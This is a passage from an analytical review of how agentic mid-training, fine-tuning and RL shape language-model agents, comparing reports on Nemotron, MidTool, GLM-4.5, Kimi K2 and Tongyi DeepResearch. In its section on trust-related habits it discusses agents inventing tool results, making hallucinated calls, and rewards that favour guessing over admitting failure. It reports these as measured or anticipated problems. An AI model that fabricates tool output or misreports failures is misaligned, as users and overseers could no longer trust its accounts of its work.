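The mid-trained model kept its lead of about two points, but RL hardly changed either model, so the result can't show whether the lead would survive RL that has a large effect. Singhal and colleagues claim only that the advantage isn't lost when RL begins, and they note that each model had a single run.

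The lead fell from 3.8 points in the paper's main table to 2.0 in a retest of the same two models with five attempts per task instead of three. Changes of this size are a reason to be careful with small gains elsewhere in the evidence.

The choice of RL tasks may also have hidden an advantage of mid-training. The team kept only tasks that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that both could learn from every task. This is sensible for a matched comparison, but it removes any task that only the mid-trained model could ever solve, and mid-training would be expected to help RL most on those tasks.

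The models differed most clearly in the attempts they made during training. The mid-trained model's attempts were 12% shorter, at about 4,600 tokens against 5,300, and earned 4.3% more reward. Even after 100 billion tokens of SFT, formatting errors such as broken tags around the reasoning appeared in 0.03% of its attempts, compared with 0.34% of the other model's. A longer RL run would probably close this gap, because any attempt with such an error received no reward.

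### Whether early imitation limits RL

One view is that imitation before RL limits what RL can reach. RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. If a behaviour has probability p in each attempt, and the model makes K independent attempts at a task, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

NVIDIA and MidTool both used 16 attempts per task. With that many attempts, a behaviour that the model shows 5% of the time will appear at least once in 56% of tasks, while one that it shows 0.1% of the time will appear in fewer than 2%. Mid-training makes useful behaviours less rare, so RL has more opportunities to reward them.

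In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to a Qwen3 model that other developers had already trained to reason at length, and gave it a tool for running code. The model rarely called the tool at first, and its calls fell to almost zero during RL, even though the reward included a small bonus for using it. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 trajectories with tool calls, it kept using the tool during RL and did much better. The initial lack of tool use had limited RL, but fine-tuning was enough to correct it, so mid-training wasn't necessary.

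*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest tasks outside the training distribution. Both approaches used the same total compute, so the advantage can't come from extra training. In the study, models also needed at least a little exposure to rare contexts in pre-training to generalise to them. The experiments covered reasoning rather than tool use, so they support the same general mechanism but give no figure for agents.

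Another view is that RL largely overwrites what a model learned earlier. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes RL runs with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, using tasks chosen for the model with the largest limit. Average responses became longer at 64,000, stayed about the same at 48,000 and became shorter at 32,000, so the direction of change depended on the context limit. The economy that NVIDIA found after SFT could therefore disappear, or become irrelevant, once RL rewards a different length.

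The RL algorithm's settings matter too. Yu and colleagues compared restrictive settings, which keep each update small, with looser ones that let the model move further from its starting point. A 4-billion-parameter model that began at 29.8% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, reached at most 40.9% with the restrictive settings and 68.1% with the looser ones. They argue that the restrictive settings kept the model from changing how it worked and from making full use of tools. The looser settings also changed how the reward treated very long answers, so the size of the updates may not explain the whole difference.

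The evidence is compatible with both views. RL seems able to change a behaviour from any earlier stage if the model shows it often enough and the reward depends on it. RL has little to reinforce when a behaviour is almost absent, and a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward may persist. This would explain why MidTool's models came to earn similar rewards in training but still behaved differently on outside benchmarks. However, this is an inference from a few experiments, and more RL might have narrowed the remaining gap, since the run lasted only 64 steps.

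Singhal and colleagues limit the share of trajectories in their mixture because too much imitation can leave a model less able to benefit from RL. They also recommend moving much of the learning from SFT into mid-training to keep SFT short. But mid-training on trajectories is also imitation, and NVIDIA's 20-step run is too short to show whether limiting their share works.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points to a similar gap in research on reasoning. It notes that one study of instruction data in pre-training measured the benefit after instruction tuning, but not after heavier SFT and RL. Another added reasoning examples in mid-training and found an improvement after RL, though with small datasets and narrow tasks.

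### Real and stitched trajectories

If the starting point affects RL, the quality of the records the model imitates should matter. Yu and colleagues compared complete runs, in which an agent really used its tool, with data from an earlier project, ReTool. ReTool's developers had replaced some steps in long written solutions with tool calls and their results. These "stitch-style" trajectories, as Yu and colleagues call them, show how to write a call, but not how an agent decides to make one or recovers when it goes wrong.

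The researchers fine-tuned two released Qwen models on each dataset and tested them on the AIME. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the 2025 problems after training on real trajectories and 3.7% after training on stitched ones. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 72.9% at least once after training on the real data and 22.2% after training on the stitched data. Before this training, it had solved 16.3% with the tool and 47.4% by reasoning alone, so the stitched data made it worse at using the tool.

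Yu and colleagues conclude that real trajectories give RL a stronger start. That is likely, since a model that almost never succeeds gets little useful reward. But they compare the real and stitched data only after SFT, and their later RL experiments start from the models trained on real trajectories. RL might have narrowed the gap. The two datasets also contain different problems and have different creators, so stitching may not explain the whole difference.

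The result is a reason for caution in mid-training, where developers often use incomplete or invented records, but it doesn't apply directly because the stitched data in this experiment was the last data the model imitated. AgentFounder's mid-training records often stop at the first tool call, yet the model did well after its developers fine-tuned it on complete trajectories.

### The argument from conflicting aims

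Su and colleagues at Tongyi Lab argue for mid-training because post-training otherwise has to teach agent skills and alignment with expert demonstrations at once, which they say creates "inherent optimization conflicts". They use "alignment" to mean behaving as an expert would throughout a task, including when a tool fails or a page is misleading. They say SFT and RL on limited examples then teach the model to copy particular patterns instead of making flexible decisions.

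In their experiments, mid-training raised scores with three different SFT sets. This could be because it relieved a conflict between learning skills and learning alignment at the same time, or because the model benefited from more examples. To tell which, one could hold the examples fixed and vary whether the model learned skills and alignment together or one after the other. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* makes the same argument about a conflict but includes no comparison with a version that skipped mid-training.

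The AgentFounder results also contain weak evidence against Su and colleagues' argument. SFT set A teaches general conversation first and agent trajectories afterwards, while set B mixes them throughout. If learning different things at once were a serious problem for the plain base model, set B should have produced worse results. Training with set B gave higher scores than set A on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 to 5.8 points. Mid-training also helped about equally with both sets, adding 5.8 points on average with A and 6.1 with B. This evidence is weak because Su and colleagues describe B as an improved version of A, and general conversation isn't what they mean by alignment.

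Yu and colleagues found the clearest conflict in these studies, in the model trained to reason at length. Even after SFT had taught it to use the tool, it ended RL only about level with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, despite starting out better at reasoning. The researchers think it had to unlearn some old habits while learning new ones. This conflict came from earlier specialised training, and mid-training could cause the same problem if it taught a habit that the finished agent didn't need.

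### Habits that matter for trust

Benchmark scores say little about several habits that affect whether people can rely on an agent:

- asking before doing something that can't be undone
- reporting that a tool call failed
- relying on actual tool responses instead of inventing them
- stopping when the task is finished or can't be completed

The closest evidence on whether models ask the user when something is missing comes from BFCL. In some of its multi-turn tasks the user leaves out a necessary detail, and in others the agent lacks a necessary tool. BFCL also has a hallucination score, based on whether a model makes a call only when one of the available functions fits the request. *MidTool* reports all three scores. Higher is better, and each cell again gives the score without mid-training, then with it.

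| Measure and model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail, 4B | 10.0 → 19.5 | 13.0 → 20.5 |
| Missing detail, 8B | 16.0 → 24.0 | 19.0 → 25.0 |
| Missing tool, 4B | 14.0 → 23.0 | 18.0 → 24.5 |
| Missing tool, 8B | 26.5 → 31.5 | 22.0 → 33.5 |
| Hallucination score, 4B | 60.5 → 57.0 | 55.2 → 60.1 |
| Hallucination score, 8B | 65.0 → 59.8 | 52.8 → 64.2 |

The mid-trained models handled tasks with missing details better, and the difference persisted after RL. MidTool's corpus includes trajectories in which the agent has to ask for information, so mid-training may have taught this directly. Part of the gain must come from greater skill at multi-turn tasks, since scores on ordinary multi-turn tasks also rose. Scores on tasks with missing details rose by more points than scores on ordinary tasks in only one of the four comparisons, so there is little sign of a separate effect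 on asking. The best model still failed three-quarters of the tasks with missing details. Asking for missing information is also a different habit from asking permission before an action such as deleting a file.

After SFT, the mid-trained models scored 3.5 and 5.2 points worse on hallucination than the models without mid-training, but after RL they scored 4.9 and 11.4 points better. Most of this reversal happened because RL lowered the scores of the models without mid-training, by 12 points for the larger one. The mid-trained models recovered during RL, but only to about the level the others had reached after SFT. Mid-training seems to have protected this behaviour from RL without improving it, though results from SFT alone would have suggested that mid-training was harmful.

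In a pilot experiment in the same study, the researchers mid-trained a small Gemma model and tested it on tasks that required tools for working with images. The share of successful tool calls rose from 58.6% to 72.3%, but the score for the answers rose only from 0.057 to 0.066 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They noticed that the model sometimes made a successful call and then failed to use the result, and they saw the same thing in web-search tasks. Getting better at calling tools evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will base its answer on what they return.

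The evidence on stopping is indirect. NVIDIA's mid-trained model hit its context and turn limits less often after SFT, but this doesn't show that it recognised impossible tasks. RL can also weaken the habit of stopping. The DeepResearch team scores a correct answer as 1 and anything else as 0, so admitting that the agent found nothing scores the same as a wrong guess. Because a guess is sometimes right, this reward favours guessing. The team also excluded some failed attempts from training, such as those that exceeded the length limit before giving an answer. This kept training stable, but it meant the model couldn't learn from those attempts to stop sooner.

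Neither NVIDIA nor MidTool's developers measured whether their agents report failed calls or ask before irreversible actions. Filters that keep only successful runs may discard examples of both behaviours. Developers use such filters on both mid-training and SFT data, so either stage could be the cause if the finished model lacks these behaviours. A reward based only on the final result would do little to correct the problem.

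A direct test would mid-train two copies of one base model on sets of trajectories that are identical except that in one set the agent always asks before deleting anything. Both copies would then go through the same SFT and RL, with no deletions in the data for either stage. After each stage of training, researchers would count how often each copy asks before deleting. MidTool's smaller model needed only about 20 billion tokens of mid-training, so the experiment wouldn't require the resources of a large laboratory.

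## What the reports disclose and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can't run the deletion experiment on GLM-4.5 or Kimi K2 because it requires control over the training data. To trace either model's behavior to a stage of training, they have to work from what the developers published: a technical report, downloadable weights and some software.

### Eleven questions about the agent data

A reader would first need to know when the agent data entered training, how many tokens it contained and what share of the mixture it made up. What a model learns from the data depends on which models wrote it, what simulated the tools, how the developers filtered the results and which tokens counted in the loss. Comparing models trained with and without the data, or testing for particular habits, could provide evidence that the data had an effect. Outsiders could check the developers' account if they had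 the data, or checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from just before and after mid-training.

The table sorts the answers for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, Tongyi DeepResearch and its forerunner AgentFounder, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Youtu-LLM and NVIDIA's recipe. The Kimi K2 entries cover its fine-tuning data, and the GLM-4.5 entries cover only its mid-training trajectories. Each row lists only the models compared on that question, so the developers of a missing model may still have answered it.

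| Question | Stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | GLM-4.5, Tongyi DeepResearch, AgentFounder, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Youtu-LLM, NVIDIA | Kimi K2 (SFT, with earlier use left open) | None |
| Number of agent tokens | Youtu-LLM, NVIDIA | Kimi K2 (rough number of examples), AgentFounder (total includes reasoning texts) | GLM-4.5, Tongyi DeepResearch, Qwen3-Coder-Next |
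| Share of the mixture | Youtu-LLM, NVIDIA | Tongyi DeepResearch (all but a "small proportion" is agent data), Qwen3-Coder-Next (a minor part) | GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 |
| Teacher models | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Kimi K2, Tongyi DeepResearch, NVIDIA | GLM-4.5 |
| Tool simulator | None | Kimi K2, Tongyi DeepResearch (design only) | GLM-4.5 |
| Filters | AgentFounder, Qwen3-Coder-Next, NVIDIA | Kimi K2 (no rejection rate) | GLM-4.5 |
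| Loss masking | NVIDIA | Tongyi DeepResearch, AgentFounder (general loss only) | GLM-4.5 |
| Comparison with and without the stage | AgentFounder, Youtu-LLM, NVIDIA | None | GLM-4.5, Tongyi DeepResearch |
| Tests of particular habits | None | NVIDIA (context use and format errors) | GLM-4.5 |
| Release of the agent data | None | NVIDIA (scripts and metadata planned) | GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 |
| Checkpoints from before and after | None | GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, Tongyi DeepResearch (a base model and the finished model) | NVIDIA |

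NVIDIA gives the most complete answers, but Singhal and colleagues take their figures on harnesses, tools and trajectory lengths from an early version of the dataset, which differs slightly from the one NVIDIA used. About 3% of the trajectories in that version have their harness labeled "unknown", so even a developer can lose track of where some of its records came from.

Exact figures also need interpretation. *Youtu-LLM* reports 1,380,327 mathematical trajectories totaling about 20 billion tokens, or roughly 14,500 tokens each. The team generated them from problems it also used in its annealing stage. The model may therefore have seen the same problems in two forms, and some of the trajectories' apparent effect could come from extra practice on familiar material.

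The Qwen3-Coder-Next report is unusually clear about the teacher and the filters, but not about the data mixture. Singhal and colleagues complain that its developers recommend combining pull requests with agent trajectories without explaining exactly how. They also say that technical reports rarely explain how developers build and weight their mid-training data. NVIDIA has an interest in making this broader criticism because it presents its own recipe as the remedy, but the table largely supports the criticism.

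### The gaps that matter most

The lack of a comparison weakens causal claims more than any other gap in the reports, and a longer description of GLM-4.5's trajectories wouldn't make up for it. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the AgentFounder results provide an estimate of the effect, though it may not apply exactly if the data differed.

Not knowing the teacher models is almost as serious, because the same habit can enter training twice. In GLM-4.5's weather example, the agent tells the user what it is about to do before it calls a tool. Suppose the finished model usually does this. If one teacher wrote the trajectories for both mid-training and SFT, both sets would contain the habit, and nobody could tell which one mattered. If only the mid-training teacher had the habit, finding it in the finished model would be good evidence that it had survived from mid-training. Knowing the teachers could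 therefore sometimes partly replace an experiment.

Loss masking affects whether a model learns to write tool responses itself. A model trained on unmasked trajectories is trained to follow its own search calls with plausible results, though in normal use the harness stops generation before it can do so. If users caught an agent inventing search results, the masking policy would be one of the first things to check.

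*GLM-4.5* says that in a later stage, RL on agent tasks, the loss included only the tokens that the model generated, not the environment's feedback. The developers don't say whether this also applied to mid-training. Alibaba's team names the standard next-token loss for Tongyi DeepResearch, and Su and colleagues print its formula for AgentFounder without a mask. Taken literally, the formula includes every token, even those in recorded tool responses. But authors often write the general formula and leave out the mask, so this is weak evidence that the team trained on tool responses.

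### What can be inferred from GLM-4.5's one sentence

Zhipu discloses in one sentence that it used "large-scale" synthetic trajectories in the last part of mid-training. Readers can infer more from that sentence by combining it with other published details.

Outsiders can, for example, put a rough ceiling on the amount of agent data. Zhipu's announcement, as Willison quotes it, lists 15 trillion tokens of general pre-training data and 7 trillion of code and reasoning data before the later stages. The total for the model is 23 trillion, which leaves about 1 trillion for all of mid-training. That trillion also had to include repository code, synthetic reasoning and long documents, so the agent trajectories must have totaled considerably less.

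The term "large-scale" doesn't set a corresponding minimum, because it has no agreed meaning. *Kimi K2* also uses it for a pipeline that produced tens of thousands of examples, and Alibaba's 300 billion tokens for AgentFounder would qualify too. At 10,000 tokens per example, 50,000 examples would total half a billion tokens, so the term could cover amounts that differ by a factor of 600.

The size of the updates during mid-training can be estimated too. Zhipu lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the curve covered all 23 trillion tokens, the rate after 22 trillion was:

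$$2.5\times10^{-5}+\frac{2.25\times10^{-4}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{22\pi}{23}\right)\approx2.6\times10^{-5}$$

The learning rate had therefore almost reached its final value before mid-training began, and the model trained on the agent data when each update was about a tenth of its largest size. The data could still have had a substantial effect, since developers often save their best data for this period.

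Zhipu's disclosure that GLM-4.5's mid-training included agent trajectories isn't enough to attribute any particular behaviour to them, including the model's high tool-call success rate in the company's own tests. Zhipu had human experts work through 52 programming tasks, called CC-Bench, with several models in the Claude Code harness. GLM-4.5's tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 86.2% for Kimi K2 and 77.1% for Qwen3-Coder. GLM-4.5 is also the only one of the three open-weight models whose developers report agent trajectories in mid-training.

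But *GLM-4.5* describes several later steps aimed at exactly this skill. The developers designed a call format that requires fewer escape characters in code. They included tool use in SFT and discarded examples that broke the calling protocol. In RL on web search and programming, they stopped any attempt with a malformed call and gave it no reward. Another RL task presented one step at a time and compared the model's call with a reference call:

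$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the format is correct and every field matches the reference}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any of these could explain a high success rate even if mid-training contributed nothing. The lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is also only 1.1 points on 52 tasks.

Zhipu published the CC-Bench trajectories, which record finished models taking a test. Despite their name, they are not the synthetic trajectories that GLM-4.5 trained on, and Willison remarks that he would call them chat transcripts. A researcher could use them to count how often each model repeats a failed command or tells the user about an error, although the conversations aren't strictly matched because the experts adapted their requests to each model's output. The counts also wouldn't show which training stage produced these behaviors.

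### The models that wrote the trajectories

The Kimi Team names more of its teacher models than Zhipu does, but not clearly for agent data. *Kimi K2* lists Kimi K1.5 and specialised in-house models as the source of candidate responses for various SFT tasks. Language models or people then judged those responses. The paper then describes a separate pipeline for agent data, with simulated users and tools, but doesn't identify the model that played the agent. K1.5 or an in-house model is a reasonable guess, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

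Zhipu refers to "existing LLMs" when describing how it built agent data for SFT. The phrase could cover Zhipu's own earlier models, other companies' open-weight models or commercial models reached through an API, so readers can't tell from it whether a closed model supplied some of the data.

The phrase may not apply to mid-training either. GLM-4.5's specialised versions, whose outputs make up much of its later SFT data, came out of post-training, so they didn't exist during mid-training. An earlier Zhipu model or another developer's model must have generated the mid-training trajectories.

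Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* attributes the planning data in mid-training to "open-source models" and the SFT trajectories to "high-performing open-source models", without naming them. If this description is complete, closed models were not the direct source of that data, but many open-source candidates remain.

Later rounds of training make the origin harder to trace. The same team describes a "data flywheel", in which an agent trained in one round generates the data for the next. AgentFounder's mid-training data also includes discarded trajectories and old search results from post-training. A behavior could start in an outside teacher model, pass into one version of the agent, and reach the next through trajectories that the developers can accurately describe as their own.

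NVIDIA names GLM-5.2 as the main teacher for SFT but does not name most of the mid-training teachers. Singhal and colleagues mention "earlier teacher models", two published sets of programming trajectories, and a small contribution from the AI search company Perplexity. Not knowing the other teachers makes it harder to judge how much of NVIDIA's gain came from them.

GLM models are now common teachers. NVIDIA used GLM-5.2 as a teacher, and GLM-4.6 generated trajectories for daVinci-Dev and GEM. Any undocumented influence on Zhipu's models could therefore reach other developers' models, even when those developers name their immediate teacher.

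An outsider could look for signs of a teacher by measuring how well a base model predicts trajectories from several candidates on the same tasks. A second base model, trained without agent data, would serve as a control:

$$\text{advantage}_T=\text{BPB}_{\text{control}}(T)-\text{BPB}_{\text{model}}(T)$$

BPB is bits per byte, and T is the set of trajectories from one candidate teacher. If the advantage is much larger for one candidate than for the others, the model has probably seen text like that candidate's. This comparison could still mislead, because the candidates may have been trained on one another's outputs. It would also work poorly on a finished model, since SFT and RL change the probabilities the model assigns to different wordings.

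### What the released weights can show

Downloadable weights let anyone test what a model does, including before fine-tuning if the developer releases the base model. To attribute a habit to mid-training, researchers need to know which point in training the weights come from. Let b again be how often a model shows the habit, with B for the model just before mid-training, M for the model just after it, and S and R for the versions after SFT and RL:

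$$b_R-b_B=(b_M-b_B)+(b_S-b_M)+(b_R-b_S)$$

With only the starting and finished models, an outsider can measure the total change in a behavior but not how much each training stage contributed. For example, if the starting model reruns tests after an edit 5% of the time and the finished model does so 80% of the time, mid-training could account for anywhere from none to all of the increase.

If the checkpoint from just after mid-training reran the tests 60% of the time, mid-training clearly taught the habit. But SFT alone might also have taken the starting model to 80%, so researchers would still have to run the same SFT on both the starting model and the mid-trained checkpoint. They wouldn't need the developer's own data, though the size of mid-training's effect would depend on the SFT data they chose, as it did for AgentFounder.

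Comparing two such checkpoints would isolate the effect of the whole stage, which for GLM-4.5 includes repository code, synthetic reasoning and long documents. Checkpoints from before and after the last part would narrow this to the combined effect of long documents and trajectories. Separating those two would take another training run without the trajectories, like the one NVIDIA did for Nemotron.

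**GLM-4.5.** The base model is available under the MIT licence, as are the finished models, according to Zhipu AI's *GLM 4.5 Base* page. It is unclear whether these weights come from before or after mid-training, because the developers seem to use "base model" for both. The base-model scores in *GLM-4.5* are for the last pre-training checkpoint, which the developers say had not trained on instruction data. Mid-training included such data, so the tested model must predate it. But in the SFT section, they describe training "the base model" on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, which seems to mean the model after mid-training.

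Outsiders can probably tell from the weights whether the base model went through mid-training. When Zhipu lengthened the sequences to 32,000 tokens at the start of mid-training, it raised a constant in the model's position encoding from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A model works properly only with roughly the constant it trained on, so a researcher could run the base model on ordinary text with each value and see which gives better predictions. If 10,000 does, the weights predate mid-training. If 1,000,000 does, they come from after the change, and good predictions far beyond 32,000 tokens would suggest that the model had also been through the last part of mid-training, which included the agent data.

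Outsiders can also examine the markers around tool calls. Zhipu gave these markers their own tokens, and a token that never appeared in training usually keeps an embedding (its internal representation) unlike those of ordinary tokens. If the base model's embeddings for the markers look trained, it has probably seen formatted tool calls. Embeddings that look untrained would be weaker evidence against tool-use training, because trajectories can also be in plain text, as MidTool's were.

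Measuring the effect of mid-training requires checkpoints from before and after it, so one base checkpoint isn't enough, whichever of the two it is. If it predates mid-training, researchers could add their own agentic stage and see how such data changes GLM-4.5. That would help them understand the method, but it wouldn't reproduce the effect of Zhipu's data.

Moonshot has released base and finished checkpoints of Kimi K2, and the base model could help settle whether agent data entered training before SFT, which is still an open question. A researcher could give the base model a list of tools and a request, with no example of a call, and measure the probability it assigns to the numbered identifiers that Kimi K2's format attaches to calls. If that probability were much higher than in other base models of similar age, the annealing data probably contained agent records in Moonshot's format.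 A low probability would not rule out trajectories in other formats. Even a positive result would not show how those records affected the model, because there is no matching checkpoint from before they were added.

**Tongyi DeepResearch.** Here the starting point is public, since Alibaba's team began with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The difficulty is at the other end. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* explains that the released model is a weighted average of several versions with different strengths:

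$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\theta^{(k)},\qquad\sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

Here θ is a full set of weights, k indexes the versions, and each α is one version's share in the average. The description of this step omits the number of versions, their shares and how their training differed. The team reports that the merged model performs about as well as the best version in each area. The merged model may behave in ways that no single version did, so even a complete record of one training run wouldn't fully explain its behavior.

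**Nemotron.** For NVIDIA's models, Singhal and colleagues publish the comparisons that are missing elsewhere, but they don't announce a release of the mid-trained checkpoints used in them. They report that mid-training reduced context-limit failures, but outsiders can't test the same two models for behavior that NVIDIA didn't measure, such as asking before deleting a file.

### Why developers may stop short

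Developers have released more material for checking benchmark scores than for checking training. Zhipu released its evaluation toolkit and RL software, and printed the full instructions for the simulated user in its tau-bench tests. Alibaba's team released scripts, tools and prompts for reproducing Tongyi DeepResearch's results. However, reproducing the benchmark scores would reveal nothing more about the mid-training data.

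Competition is a likely reason for withholding these details. A company that releases its weights gives up one advantage, and its data pipeline is among the few it has left. A detailed account of teachers, prompts and filters would save a rival months of trial and error. Trajectories would be even more valuable, since another developer could train on them directly. A developer may also lack the right to publish some of its data. NVIDIA, for example, would presumably need Perplexity's agreement to release the data Perplexity contributed.

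Some comparisons are missing because they would take too much compute and time. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the parameters used for each token. By that measure, GLM-4.5's mid-training took about 30 times as much compute as AgentFounder's. A proper comparison would also need a second round of SFT and RL. RL on agent tasks is time-consuming, according to Zhipu, which tested several of its RL choices on a smaller experimental model. NVIDIA ran its RL check only on the smaller Nemotron model because the larger one required too much compute.

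But cost is a weaker explanation for why there is no published comparison at all. Mid-training accounted for only about 4% of GLM-4.5's tokens before post-training, and the part that included the trajectories accounted for even less. Zhipu could have tested the trajectories on its smaller model, as it did with RL. It may have done so without publishing the result.

The developers can fairly answer that they disclose far more than closed laboratories do. Alibaba's team points out that most deep research systems are closed and that outsiders can't see their intermediate steps. Nobody outside such a company can probe its base model or inspect its weights. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report has only one sentence on this point, but readers can criticize its brevity only because Zhipu published a detailed report.

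Some of the missing information would be easy to provide. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training, so they could release those from just before and after mid-training without any new runs. Outsiders could then test for behaviors that the developers never thought to measure, and the developers would not have to reveal the trajectories to competitors. It would also help to disclose the number of agent tokens in the mixture, the names of the teacher models, and whether tool responses counted in the loss.
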